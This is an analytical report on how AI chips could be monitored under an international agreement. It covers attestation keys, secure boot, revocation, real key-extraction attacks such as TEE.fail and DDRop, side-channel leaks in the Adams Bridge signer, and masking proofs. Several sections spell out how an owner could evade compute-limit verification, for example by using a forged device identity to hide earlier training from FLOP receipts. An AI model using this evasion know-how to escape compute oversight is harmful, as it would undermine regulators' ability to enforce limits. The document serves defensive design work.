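For secure boot and update checks, the device holds only public keys. The owner may read these but must not be able to change them, and the signers keep the matching private keys secret elsewhere. Rollback protection needs no secret, because anyone may know the counter's value as long as nobody can lower it.

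CHIPS Alliance (2025), the consortium that hosts the Caliptra root of trust, makes the same distinction in Caliptra's specification. The version counter and the keys that check firmware need only integrity. The device's root secret and every private key the device derives from it also need confidentiality.

Attacks on integrity also spread less easily. An owner who wants to reset the counters on 1,000 devices has to attack each one, whereas a copied secret can be used anywhere, without the device it came from.

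| Function | What must be secret | What must be unalterable | Who holds the secret | What fails if it leaks or changes | Reach of one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Private signing keys | Boot program, public keys | Signers | Unapproved firmware starts | All devices, if enough signers' keys leak |
| Policy updates and licences | Private signing keys | List of signers, threshold | Signers | Unapproved rules take effect | All devices, if enough signers' keys leak |
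| Rollback protection | Nothing | Monotonic counter | Nobody | Old firmware runs again | No secret to leak; each altered counter affects one device |
| Measured boot | Nothing (with DICE, the root secret) | Recorded hashes | With DICE, the device | Reports name the wrong firmware | One device |
| Remote attestation | Attestation key and root secret | Code that uses the key | The device | Anyone with the key can forge reports | One device, if each has its own key |
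| Device certificates | Manufacturer's certificate key | Verifier's copy of the manufacturer's public key | Manufacturer | Verifiers accept devices that don't exist | Any number of false devices |
| Encrypted links | Session keys, and the private keys that protect them | Partners' public keys | Devices at both ends | Outsiders read or forge traffic | The devices that share the link |

Some designs need extra secrets. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, for example, encrypt their firmware, so the device has to hold a decryption key. If that key leaks, outsiders can read the code but can't sign an altered version. An open-source guarantee processor has no reason to encrypt its firmware.

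A boot scheme that uses a shared symmetric key is much more fragile than one that uses signatures. The device checks a message authentication code, and anyone who has the key for checking that code can also create a valid one for forged firmware. AMD's microcode check had a similar weakness, because every processor contained the one key a forger needed.

Attestation can also use symmetric keys. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each electricity meter its own secret key and registers a matching record with the network's management system. This suits cheap devices, but anyone who copied those records could forge reports from every meter. Under a treaty, the verifier could also invent a report and accuse the owner of breaking the rules.

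In the design by Petrie and Aarne, a leaked private key could expose encrypted traffic recorded earlier. Each guarantee processor picks a session key and sends it to its partners, encrypted with their public keys. Someone who records the traffic and later extracts a partner's private key could recover the session key and read everything sent under it. To prevent this, the devices could create a fresh ML-KEM key pair for every session and erase it afterwards.

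### One leaked key among 100,000 chips

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each with a guarantee processor with its own attestation key. A regulator keeps a register of the matching public keys. Together the chips perform 10^26 FLOP a month, or 10^21 each.

If an owner extracts a device's key, a program on a laptop can answer the regulator's challenges as that device, and the owner can move the real chip elsewhere. Location checks may not reveal this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supporting an audited chip register with challenges that measure how quickly each chip replies, since a distant chip takes longer. But Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that a decoy with the extracted key can stay behind and reply on time. The same decoy could send the regular "all OK" signal that Petrie and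 Aarne suggest using to detect devices that someone has opened.

The damage depends on how the regulator counts devices. If it only checks that every machine can produce a valid report, the owner can use device 17's key a thousand times. If the register allows each identity only one active session, the owner can use the key for one false device. That hides at most 10^21 FLOP a month, or one hundred-thousandth of the data centre's total, so hiding 1% would take 1,000 extractions.

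The rule also exposes some thefts, because two active sessions under one identity show that somebody has copied a key. This works only against thieves other than the owner, because an owner who cheats can keep the real device offline.

Physical inspections complement the register. If f of the N registered devices are false and inspectors visit s at random, the chance that they find none is about

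(1 − f/N)^s

If 1,000 of 100,000 devices are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If just one is false, the chance is 0.3%, but one false device hardly matters if it hides only its own work.

Unfortunately, one false device can do more than that. In Petrie and Aarne's system for counting FLOP, the receipts that travel with the data list every device that contributed and how much each has computed. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP per model, and the owner does the following:

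1. The registered chips train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the owner saves the result.
2. The owner wants to continue training but hide the first stage. Normally the saved model would count as outside data, for which Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor's explanation or a delay of months.
3. Software posing as device 17 sends the saved model to the other chips as its own new work, with a receipt that shows only a small amount of computation.
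4. The honest devices add another 9 × 10^25 FLOP and certify a total only slightly above that. The true total is 1.8 × 10^26.

The other 99,999 devices have followed their specification. Limiting each identity to one session doesn't prevent this, because the owner needs only one. The receiving devices could reject a complete model from a device that reports almost no computation, but the owner might then feed it in gradually. The harm from a leak is therefore not necessarily proportional to the number of leaked keys.

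### Shared keys and the manufacturer

If all 100,000 devices shared one attestation key, an attacker who extracted it once could create any number of false devices, and revoking the key would cut off every genuine device. Sharing each key among fewer devices reduces the damage. If 100 devices share a key and the register limits that key to 100 sessions, one leak allows at most 100 false devices.

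For privacy, some manufacturers offer keys that don't identify the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, describes two kinds of signing key. One is unique to each chip, and its certificate identifies the chip. The other is for cloud companies that don't want customers to recognise individual machines, and its certificate omits the chip's identity. A treaty would need the chip-specific key, because a regulator could not limit each chip to one session with the other kind.

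Separate keys also help only if extracting each one takes separate effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a party could build a backdoor into the guarantee processor or its enclosure to allow key extraction. A state with such a backdoor might collect thousands of keys almost as easily as one.

A leak of the manufacturer's certificate key would be worse still, because the thief could certify devices that don't exist. *TrustMee* (2026), a proposal for checking attestation evidence, acknowledges that it can't detect false endorsements from a compromised party that verifiers trust, and describes this as a general problem for attestation systems.

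A register of device public keys, compiled during manufacture, would help if the certificate key were stolen. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of these keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. The thief could still certify an extra device, number 100,001, but verifiers would not find its key in any of the tables. Replacement certificates would need to be controlled just as carefully, or the thief could "renew" device 17 with a new key.

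The factory may also see the devices' own secrets. Caliptra can generate its root secret inside the chip, or receive it from outside equipment during manufacture. That equipment could keep a copy, or put the same secret into several chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain their processors' root keys, so a government could order them to hand over the keys. The essay calls this speculative. For a treaty, the possibility is reason enough to generate the secret inside the chip and let every party inspect the process.

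### From a leaked key to a useless proof

When a verifier accepts a genuine report, it can draw a series of conclusions:

1. The signature is valid, so device D made the report.
2. Measured boot works, so D had started the firmware named in the report.
3. Secure boot and rollback protection work, so the signers had approved that firmware and D had not gone back to an older version.
4. The firmware counts operations correctly, so the total is right.

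A leaked key breaks the first step, and every later step depends on that one. The goal in the Tamarin example had an exception for a revealed key, so a verifier that can't rule out a leak can't draw the later conclusions, even if the boot proofs are sound.

The forger doesn't need to defeat the version checks either. The firmware is open source, and its approved hashes and the current policy number are public, so a forged report can contain all the latest values. It may even look more up to date than an honest report from a device that is waiting for an update.

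The boot and update proofs still hold on the devices themselves, so if the owner has read device 17's key but changed nothing else, device 17 still refuses unsigned firmware and old versions. A leak therefore does less damage to rules that the device enforces by itself. But Petrie and Aarne also consider granting licences only to owners who send evidence of compliance. Under that scheme, an owner who had the key could discard device 17's true report, send a forged one and receive a genuine licence, which device 17 would accept.

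How much a forger can claim depends on which secret leaked. With DICE, which derives each layer's secret from the layer before, there are three cases:

| What leaks | What the forger can claim | What stops the forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key for one firmware version | That version, with any policy number or FLOP total | Install new firmware and reject the old version |
| The first layer's secret, CDI₀ | Any later firmware on top of the same first layer | Replace the first layer, which also changes the device's identity |
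| The root secret, UDS | Any firmware, including versions released later | Give the device a new identity, or replace it |

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that each AMD chip similarly derives a different key for each firmware version through a one-way function, so the key for version 6 doesn't reveal the key for version 7. But researchers have extracted the root seed from one generation of chips, which lets them forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

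### Stealing from the signers

Stealing the signers' keys is harder but affects every device. If three of five governments must sign an update, a thief needs three keys, none of which is in the owner's data centre. If each government independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its key during the treaty, the chance that at least three do is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single signer.

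The five governments' keys may not be independent of each other. If all five governments keep their keys in the same model of hardware, one flaw could expose them all. For one type of signing key, CHIPS Alliance recommends generating the keys in several hardware security modules (tamper-resistant machines for storing keys) in different parts of the world. Governments should also use modules from different makers. They need backups too, because if three of the five lost their keys altogether, no update could ever pass.

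With three stolen keys, a thief could sign firmware that all 100,000 devices would accept. But the new firmware has a different hash, which an otherwise intact device records during measured boot and signs with its attestation key. With DICE, the new firmware can't obtain the old firmware's attestation key to hide the change. A verifier would detect the change, provided that it gets its list of approved hashes directly from the governments and doesn't accept firmware just because it has three valid signatures.

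By contrast, a stolen device key gives the owner no power over other devices, but the verifier sees nothing wrong. Device keys are therefore the greater worry in a system that only reports, while stolen signing keys could be worse in one that enforces rules, since the owner might remove the limits from the entire data centre before anyone could respond.

After a key is stolen, the governments may not know what the thief has signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signer can prove it signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key. A thief who has copied the key elsewhere leaves no such evidence.

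The devices also have to stop accepting the stolen keys. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes an earlier design in which the manufacturer can permanently cancel a signing key, but only during manufacturing, which doesn't help if a key leaks after the chips have shipped. Caliptra can cancel keys in the field by burning fuses, and has room for four conventional and four ML-DSA keys from the vendor. An owner who benefits from the theft will try to block the cancellation, so cancelling the stolen keys should be a condition for the next licence. The thief might also try to replace the list of signers and lock the governments out, which is another reason to require more than three signatures to change the list.

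### Revocation and recovery

Verifiers revoke a device's key by refusing to accept it. Someone has to know about the leak first, and an owner who extracts a key without damaging the chip has no reason to report it.

Caliptra's certificates suit a verifier that keeps a list of good keys better than one that keeps a list of bad keys. The certificate for a device's permanent identity is valid until the end of 9999, so the verifier can't rely on it to expire. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking the certificates of renewable identities. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to keep a list of the ones they accept, or to revoke a certificate authority further up the chain, which would also make verifiers reject other devices that depend on it.

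Past reports are harder to deal with. In *Aegon* (2026), a system in which Android phones sign receipts for web content, revoking a phone's key invalidates new receipts but not earlier ones. This makes sense if the key leaked recently, but a regulator will rarely know the date. If inspectors last examined device 17 in March and discover the leak in September, the regulator should doubt all the device's reports from those six months, as well as the totals of any training run that received data from it.

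*Attestable Audit* (2026), a system for certifying software without disclosing it, is stricter. If the manufacturer revokes the platform version that issued a certificate, the certificate becomes invalid, and somebody must rerun the computation on a repaired machine. Rerunning is reasonable for a software audit, but not for a month of training on 100,000 chips. A developer who had saved snapshots of the chips' memory could instead let auditors rerun parts of the training, if the regulator had received hashes of those snapshots before the leak.

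A verifier can trust a device again once four conditions hold:

1. Somebody has fixed the weakness that exposed the key.
2. The device has a new secret that the attacker has never had.
3. The verifier has learned the new public key in a way that the attacker could not imitate.
4. Verifiers reject the old key.

Recovery is easiest when a firmware bug exposes the key for one version and the root secret stays safe. The owner installs the corrected firmware, the device derives a new key, and verifiers raise the minimum version they accept. Verifiers may have to wait briefly before doing so, because AMD's chips can keep signing with the old version's key after an update until AMD's servers provide the new certificates. A verifier that raised its minimum immediately could reject machines that already had the fix.

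If the root secret leaks, new firmware doesn't help. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains that once the manufacturer locks the fuses that hold this secret, nobody can overwrite them during the device's lifetime, although they may be erasable when the device is retired. But Caliptra also has 256 bits of blank fuses for *field entropy*, random data that the owner can add later. The device combines this data with the root secret to create a new identity, which an attacker who copied only the root secret can't calculate. The fuses have room for only a few such renewals.

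The third condition is the hardest to meet because the device signs its new public key with its old identity key, and an attacker with the root secret can sign a false key the same way. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects owners to add the field entropy in a controlled setting, register the new key there, and afterwards ignore any other key signed with the old identity key. This procedure assumes that the owner is honest, so for a guarantee processor, inspectors would have to carry it out themselves and in person.

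If the owner got the root secret through a physical attack, they can probably extract the new one the same way. Renewing 100,000 identities would then be only a stopgap until someone improved the enclosure or replaced the chips. Blockchain networks that rely on attestation faced this problem in 2025, after researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers and forged reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A regulator can't choose which data centres it oversees, but it can send inspectors to check that each registered device is still inside an intact enclosure.

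## How well has real hardware kept its keys secret?

The forged reports that alarmed the operators of those networks came from physical attacks on servers' memory. The most important was TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025. A TEE, or *trusted execution environment*, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects programs from whoever operates the computer.

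### An Intel key for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting a secret key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. They did this by observing the encrypted data travelling between the server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

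The key they extracted certifies a machine's attestation keys. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time required at about 15 minutes. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

The attacker needs physical access to the memory and control of the operating system. The owner of a data centre has both.

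WireTap, an earlier attack by the same researchers, extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes from servers with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from a separate group, also attacked Intel servers with DDR4, using a device on the memory connection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* points out that TEE.fail matters more because it works on DDR5, which the latest Intel and AMD servers use.

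The assumption that failed was that encrypted memory reveals nothing useful. These servers encrypt a piece of data P, stored at address a, as

C = E(K, a, P)

where K is a secret key inside the processor. Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer without K can still see which answers are the same, and learning one of them reveals all the rest. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach a terabyte.

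TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from one. Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor to show that the connection to the GPU is genuine. After forging the processor's report, the researchers could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks. As in the relay attacks on attested TLS, every GPU signature was real, but the report described the wrong machine. A guarantee processor should therefore not rely on the server's main processor to show which AI chip it is monitoring.

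Protecting only the attestation key would not have been enough either. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a protected program on a blockchain node, which gave them a master key shared by all the network's nodes. In a guarantee processor, the keys for encrypted links need the same protection as the attestation key.

### Why no proof excluded this

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's ECDSA code on an AMD server. The code was not at fault, as its timing does not depend on the key. HACL*'s secret-independence theorem would not have ruled out this attack, because it doesn't cover what an attacker reads from memory, encrypted or not. Researchers could prove a stronger theorem about an attacker who also sees ciphertexts, but they would first have to know that the hardware exposes ciphertexts in a repeating form.

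The formal analyses of TDX and SEV-SNP assume that keys stay secret or make exceptions for leaks, so TEE.fail doesn't contradict them. But their guarantees no longer apply to a machine whose key has leaked.

A more recent attack forges attestation reports without extracting any key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, present a device that costs $159 in parts and causes a server to keep using old data from memory. Installing it takes minutes, and the attacker does the rest in software. Intel's encryption lets the processor confirm that data decrypts properly, but not that it is the latest version. On a TDX server, the researchers ran a virtual machine of their own and obtained a valid report that gave it the measurement of a different, trusted one.

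An analyst would have needed a rule that lets the attacker change the recorded measurement to expose this problem. A key-reveal rule would have missed it because the key stays secret. Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that forges reports on AMD's SEV-SNP.

### What the manufacturers have changed

Intel and AMD both say their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the new research does not change this position, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Intel has also told the researchers that a microcode update could not repair its processors' memory encryption. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until they are replaced.

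This position is defensible for cloud computing, where the customer relies on the cloud company's physical security to keep attackers away from the machines. It doesn't help a regulator who suspects the company that provides that security.

Intel has made some minor changes. The researchers had set up an automated service that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. But the sample verification tool that came with the service used a saved copy of the old list, so it continued to accept the fakes. To avoid this, a regulator's verifier would need to fetch the current list every time it checked a report.

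*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by Intel engineers, describes a signed statement that links an attested machine's identity to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A customer could then reject a valid report from a machine that belongs to an attacker. Under a treaty, the owner is the party under suspicion, so its own statement would add little. The draft lets someone other than the owner sign, so inspectors could issue these statements after examining each machine. Inspectors would probably want the statements to expire sooner than Intel's default of five years.

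In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, after the next generation of server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will focus on TDX instead. TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX, so switching to it does not address the problem. Nvidia does not appear to have announced any change to its GPU attestation in response to TEE.fail.

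AMD's new chips with a protective layer of sensors are a more substantial step, but they belong to a product line for embedded systems, not servers. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the first samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. The chips will support ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and will be able to require more than one kind of signature at boot, which would suit a guarantee processor.

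### Power measurements of Adams Bridge

Keeping a key on the chip stops an attacker from reading it off a memory connection, but the chip's power consumption can still reveal it. The best-documented example for a guarantee processor is Adams Bridge, the circuit that computes ML-DSA signatures in the Caliptra root of trust.

In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh measured how much power an early version from October 2024 used while signing messages. With 10,000 measurements, they could recover parts of the secret key, with a reported success rate of 99.99%. Earlier attacks on hardware for the same algorithm had needed at least 50,000 measurements. An attacker with the whole key could forge certificates.

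The researchers attacked the Adams Bridge design on a reprogrammable test chip, not a finished product. That version of the design had no protection against power measurements and wasn't documented as having any. It also signed without fresh randomness, which made its behaviour more predictable. The circuit clears its registers to zero between operations so that no secrets remain, but this safety feature helped the attack by giving the researchers a known starting point for interpreting the power measurements.

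The designers then added *masking*, which splits a secret number s into two random-looking shares:

s = s₀ + s₁ (mod q)

The circuit picks s₀ at random each time and computes with the two shares separately. Neither share alone reveals anything about s, so an attacker has to combine information about both. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026), in *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA*, say that masking makes Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit about six times as large, and propose a method that adds less circuitry. Caliptra's designers masked only some steps, and for others rely on shuffling, which varies the order of the operations.

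To look for remaining leaks, engineers compare two sets of power measurements, A with a fixed secret and B with random ones. At each moment they calculate

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(variance_A/n + variance_B/n)

where n is the number of measurements in each set. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 suggests a leak. Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026), in *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, report tests with up to one million measurements, which found no remaining leaks of the simplest kind (those visible at a single moment) in the circuit's critical parts.

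This is a good result, but passing the test at one million measurements doesn't rule out a leak. For a given leak, the expected score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a leak that scores about 1 at a million measurements would reach 4.5 at about 20 million. The circuit can produce a million signatures in roughly four minutes, so an owner may be able to collect enough. Limiting the device to one report an hour would mean that 10,000 signatures took 14 months and a million took 114 years. But the limit would also have to cover any signatures that the owner can trigger by restarting the device.

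### What outside researchers found

Saarinen (2025) had criticised the masking in a May 2025 talk, *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, before the designers published their paper. The talk examined version 1.0, which already had some masking. Saarinen simulated the circuit and estimated its power consumption by counting how many bits changed in each clock cycle. After 11,000 simulated measurements, the score reached 185, far above the threshold of 4.5. The largest leak occurred when the circuit loaded the secret key, which it stored without masking.

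Saarinen didn't recover a key, and said leakage alone does not mean an attacker could recover one efficiently. The circuit processes many bits at once, so each measurement reveals relatively little about any single bit. Leaks are also much easier to find in a simulation because it lacks the electrical noise of a real chip.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests in the designers' slides, *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation*, cover polynomial multiplication and a transformation that follows it, but not key loading. However, Saarinen also found leaks and suspected bugs in the arithmetic circuits. The designers may have fixed these since, because their 2026 paper describes a newer design that also handles ML-KEM. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) dates the first release with ML-KEM support to October 2025.

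In another outside analysis, *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) first reported that a masked part of the circuit passed a simulated leakage test with a score of 3.36. After they corrected the test inputs, the same part failed, with scores of 5.98 at 1,000 measurements and 13.18 at 10,000. The test also picked up an unmasked step next to the masked one, so the leak may come from there. They found that the shuffling offers only 64 possible orders for each layer of the calculation, far fewer than a full random shuffle. They did not recover a key either.

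### How much of this applies to a guarantee processor

TEE.fail and DDRop depend on data passing through memory modules that the attacker can reach. In the flexHEG design, the memory sits inside the secure enclosure, and the guarantee processor could keep its attestation key on the chip. An owner would then have to defeat the enclosure before trying either attack. A guarantee processor built from an ordinary server processor would have both weaknesses. Any count of training operations stored outside the chip would also need protection against being replaced with an older copy, just as the policy number does.

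The power measurements are harder to dismiss because the owner controls the enclosure's electricity supply. The AI chip draws several hundred watts, which would hide much of the signal, but the owner could leave that chip idle while the guarantee processor signs. The designers would need to smooth the power supply inside the enclosure as well as mask the signing circuit. They would also have to test the manufactured chip, since neither a simulation nor a reprogrammable test chip behaves exactly like it.

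Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, and the strongest of these have a much better record. They erase their keys when someone tries to open them, and nobody appears to have published a physical attack that extracts keys from a module certified at level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140. Certified chips without a tamper-detecting enclosure have done less well. In 2024, the researcher Thomas Roche recovered a signing key from a YubiKey, a login device with a certified security chip, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions.

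Certification also has limits. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, evaluators try to break the product and score attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment they require. In Saarinen's example, experts need less than a week to find an attack, less than a month to use it, and fewer than ten samples. The attack scores 28 points, and the highest category starts at 31. A state could devote far more effort than that.

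The lack of a published break is good evidence that no hobbyist can do to these modules what TEE.fail did to Intel's servers. It is much weaker evidence about states, which have little reason to publish their methods, so it is compatible with Petrie and Aarne's estimate that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Keys on the chip inside a good enclosure may be secure enough for a company under domestic regulation, but the parties to a treaty should expect that a determined state will eventually extract some keys.

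## Can proofs or design reduce the dependence on secret keys?

A device can't sign a report without a secret, so no design removes the dependence completely. But designers can make a key harder to steal and a stolen key less useful, and some of these protections come with a proof.

### Splitting a secret into three

Adams Bridge, the signing circuit in Caliptra, splits secret numbers into two shares. To split a number s into three, the circuit picks s₀ and s₁ at random and computes

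s₂ = s − s₀ − s₁ (mod q)

If q is 10 and the secret is 7, the shares might be 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17 and leave remainder 7 when divided by 10. Someone who sees the 4 and the 9 still needs the last share, which could be any digit, so every secret from 0 to 9 fits equally well. The same is true of any two shares.

The circuit also has to compute with the shares, and no wire along the way may give too much away. Addition is easy because the circuit can add each share separately. Multiplication is harder because every share of one number has to meet every share of the other. In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, solved this for single bits, where addition is exclusive-or. With three shares of a and three of b, there are nine products aᵢbⱼ. For each pair i < j, the circuit draws a fresh random bit zᵢⱼ and computes

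zⱼᵢ = (zᵢⱼ ⊕ aᵢbⱼ) ⊕ aⱼbᵢ

Output share i combines aᵢbᵢ with the two z values whose first index is i. The random bits cancel when the output shares are added.

The brackets matter because adding the random bit first prevents a leak. Suppose the circuit combined a₀b₁ and a₁b₀ first, and an attacker watched the wire carrying the result and the one carrying a₂. When the first wire carries a 1, a₀ and a₁ can't both be 0. Three equally likely cases remain, and in two of them a₀ ⊕ a₁ = 1. Since the attacker knows a₂, they can then guess the secret bit a correctly two times out of three.

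Ishai and colleagues proved that a circuit can be built so that an attacker who sees any t of its wires in a clock cycle learns nothing about the secret. This holds whether the values leak through power consumption, radio emissions or a needle on the wire. Their construction splits each secret value into 2t + 1 shares, so it needs five shares if the attacker sees two wires. Later versions need only t + 1, or three. The circuit grows roughly with the square of t. No construction can protect every circuit against an attacker who sees all its wires.

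*Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (Kura and Takashima, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover describes a simulator, a program that receives at most t of the t + 1 input shares and produces values with exactly the same probabilities as those the attacker sees. The attacker's observations therefore reveal nothing about the secret input, because t shares alone reveal nothing about it.

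### From wires to power measurements

A power measurement doesn't show two wires exactly. It gives a noisy total for the whole circuit. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, in *Unifying Leakage Models*, showed that the theorem still helps. They first prove that sufficiently noisy measurements are no more useful than a game in which the attacker learns each value with a small probability ε and otherwise learns nothing about it. They then show that the attacker in this game rarely learns more than t values. If ε is 1%, for example, the attacker gets all three stored shares only once in a million attempts. (A real computation involves many more values, so the true odds are worse.)

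This argument requires the noise in each operation to be independent of the rest, but real circuits can combine shares in ways the designer didn't intend. Suppose a register holds s₀ and then s₁, where the secret is s = s₀ ⊕ s₁. The power it uses depends on which bits flip, and those are the bits of s that equal 1. One measurement can therefore leak information about the secret even though no wire carried it. Signals also reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may briefly mix values that should stay apart (a glitch).

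Kura and Takashima cite several flaws that researchers found in handwritten masking proofs. Software can check the masking instead. *aLEAKator* (Amiot, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates a processor and writes the value on each wire as a formula. The tool then tries to eliminate the secrets from each formula. If s is a secret bit and r is a random bit that appears nowhere else, then s ⊕ r is also a random bit, so the tool can replace it with r. A wire is safe if no secret remains in its formula.

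The tool accounts for glitches and for changes between successive values. It verified a complete AES program with two shares on several small processors, in 19 to 39 minutes each. The researchers also measured the power use of two Arm processors and found that the programs the tool had rejected leaked, while the corrected versions showed no leak.

But the tool considers only one observation at a time and ignores electrical interference between neighbouring wires. The result also depends on what counts as one observation. If a design masks all eight bits of a byte with the same random bit, each bit looks random by itself, but anyone who sees the whole byte knows the secret is either that byte or its inverse. Amiot and colleagues therefore recommend checking whole signals rather than single bits.

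A guarantee processor would need such a proof for ML-DSA, which is harder to mask than AES, and Adams Bridge leaves some steps unmasked. A well-equipped laboratory might also make more observations than any such proof allows for. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) showed that chip imaging can read all of a circuit's registers at once, so extra shares increase the attacker's effort only in proportion to their number.

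### A circuit that reveals no more than its specification

HACL*'s proof of secret independence covers C code and assumes that certain instructions always take the same time. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a method developed at MIT that also checks the processor. Knox proves that a small security module's circuit and software reveal no more than a short specification allows. The researchers verified three simple modules, including one that generates one-time login codes.

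*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, presented Parfait in 2024. Parfait is the successor to Knox and can handle public-key signatures, which Knox could not. The paper's main example is a module that signs certificates with ECDSA. Its specification is about 40 lines long and has only two commands, one to load the keys and one to sign a message, and neither returns a key. The module derives the random number for each signature from a secret and a counter, and it stops signing when the counter runs out so that no random number is repeated. A repeat would expose the private key.

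The proof compares two situations:

1. An attacker has the real module, and can set its input wires and read its output wires in every clock cycle.
2. The attacker instead has an emulator, a program that doesn't know the key. The emulator can only send commands to the specification and use the answers.

The proof shows that the attacker can't distinguish the real device from an emulator that reproduces its outputs cycle by cycle without the key. The outputs and their timing therefore reveal nothing about the key beyond what the specified answers reveal.

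For example, signing can fail for several reasons, but the specification gives the same reply for all of them. If the real module's reply time depended on the reason, the emulator couldn't determine which delay to imitate, and the proof would fail. The code therefore always computes a signature and blanks it at the end if any check has failed.

Parfait divides the work into five levels, from the specification through Low*, C and assembly to the circuit, and proves that each level reveals no more than the one above. It reuses HACL*'s code and proofs. The signing module has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, including a slightly simplified version of Ibex, OpenTitan's processor core. Checking the circuit took 80 hours of computing time. Athalye and colleagues later switched to a different core with only two more hours of developer work.

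This is probably the closest existing model for a guarantee processor's signing component. It would need changes for ML-DSA, which sometimes discards a signature attempt and tries again, so signing time varies. The specification would have to allow the number of attempts to leak, and somebody would have to show that the leak is harmless.

Parfait's proof also assumes that the owner can reach only the device's digital connections. It excludes physical attacks, such as measuring power, temperature or radio emissions, so masking and the enclosure have to protect against these.

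### Keys that depend on an intact enclosure

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. For example, when a chip's memory powers on, each cell tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip can derive the key again each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off.

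The enclosure itself can serve as a PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh of electrodes whose electrical properties differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. The device measures the mesh to derive a key, which it uses to decrypt its other keys. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key, even if the device has no battery. But ordinary environmental changes also affect the measurements, so the design has to tolerate them and still detect a small hole. This would be especially difficult around an AI chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

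Petrie and Aarne also point out that deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. They add that the key is exposed while the device uses it, because it has to pass along wires and sit in registers. A PUF that can generate many different keys doesn't solve this problem, since the device needs the same key each time it decrypts the same data. A better solution is to arrange the enclosure so that no instrument can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

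Losing the key stops the device from signing reports, but the AI chip can still run. Designers could use the PUF to encrypt firmware that the chip needs, but an attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could restart every chip. PUFs are therefore better suited to verification than to enforcement.

For enforcement, the enclosure also has to disable the AI chip. One option Petrie and Aarne suggest is to discharge capacitors into the chip, which could work as an add-on to existing hardware. Another is to build in thousands or millions of one-time switches that stop the chip from working once they change, but this requires the chip maker's help. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*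 rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates one to five years of development.

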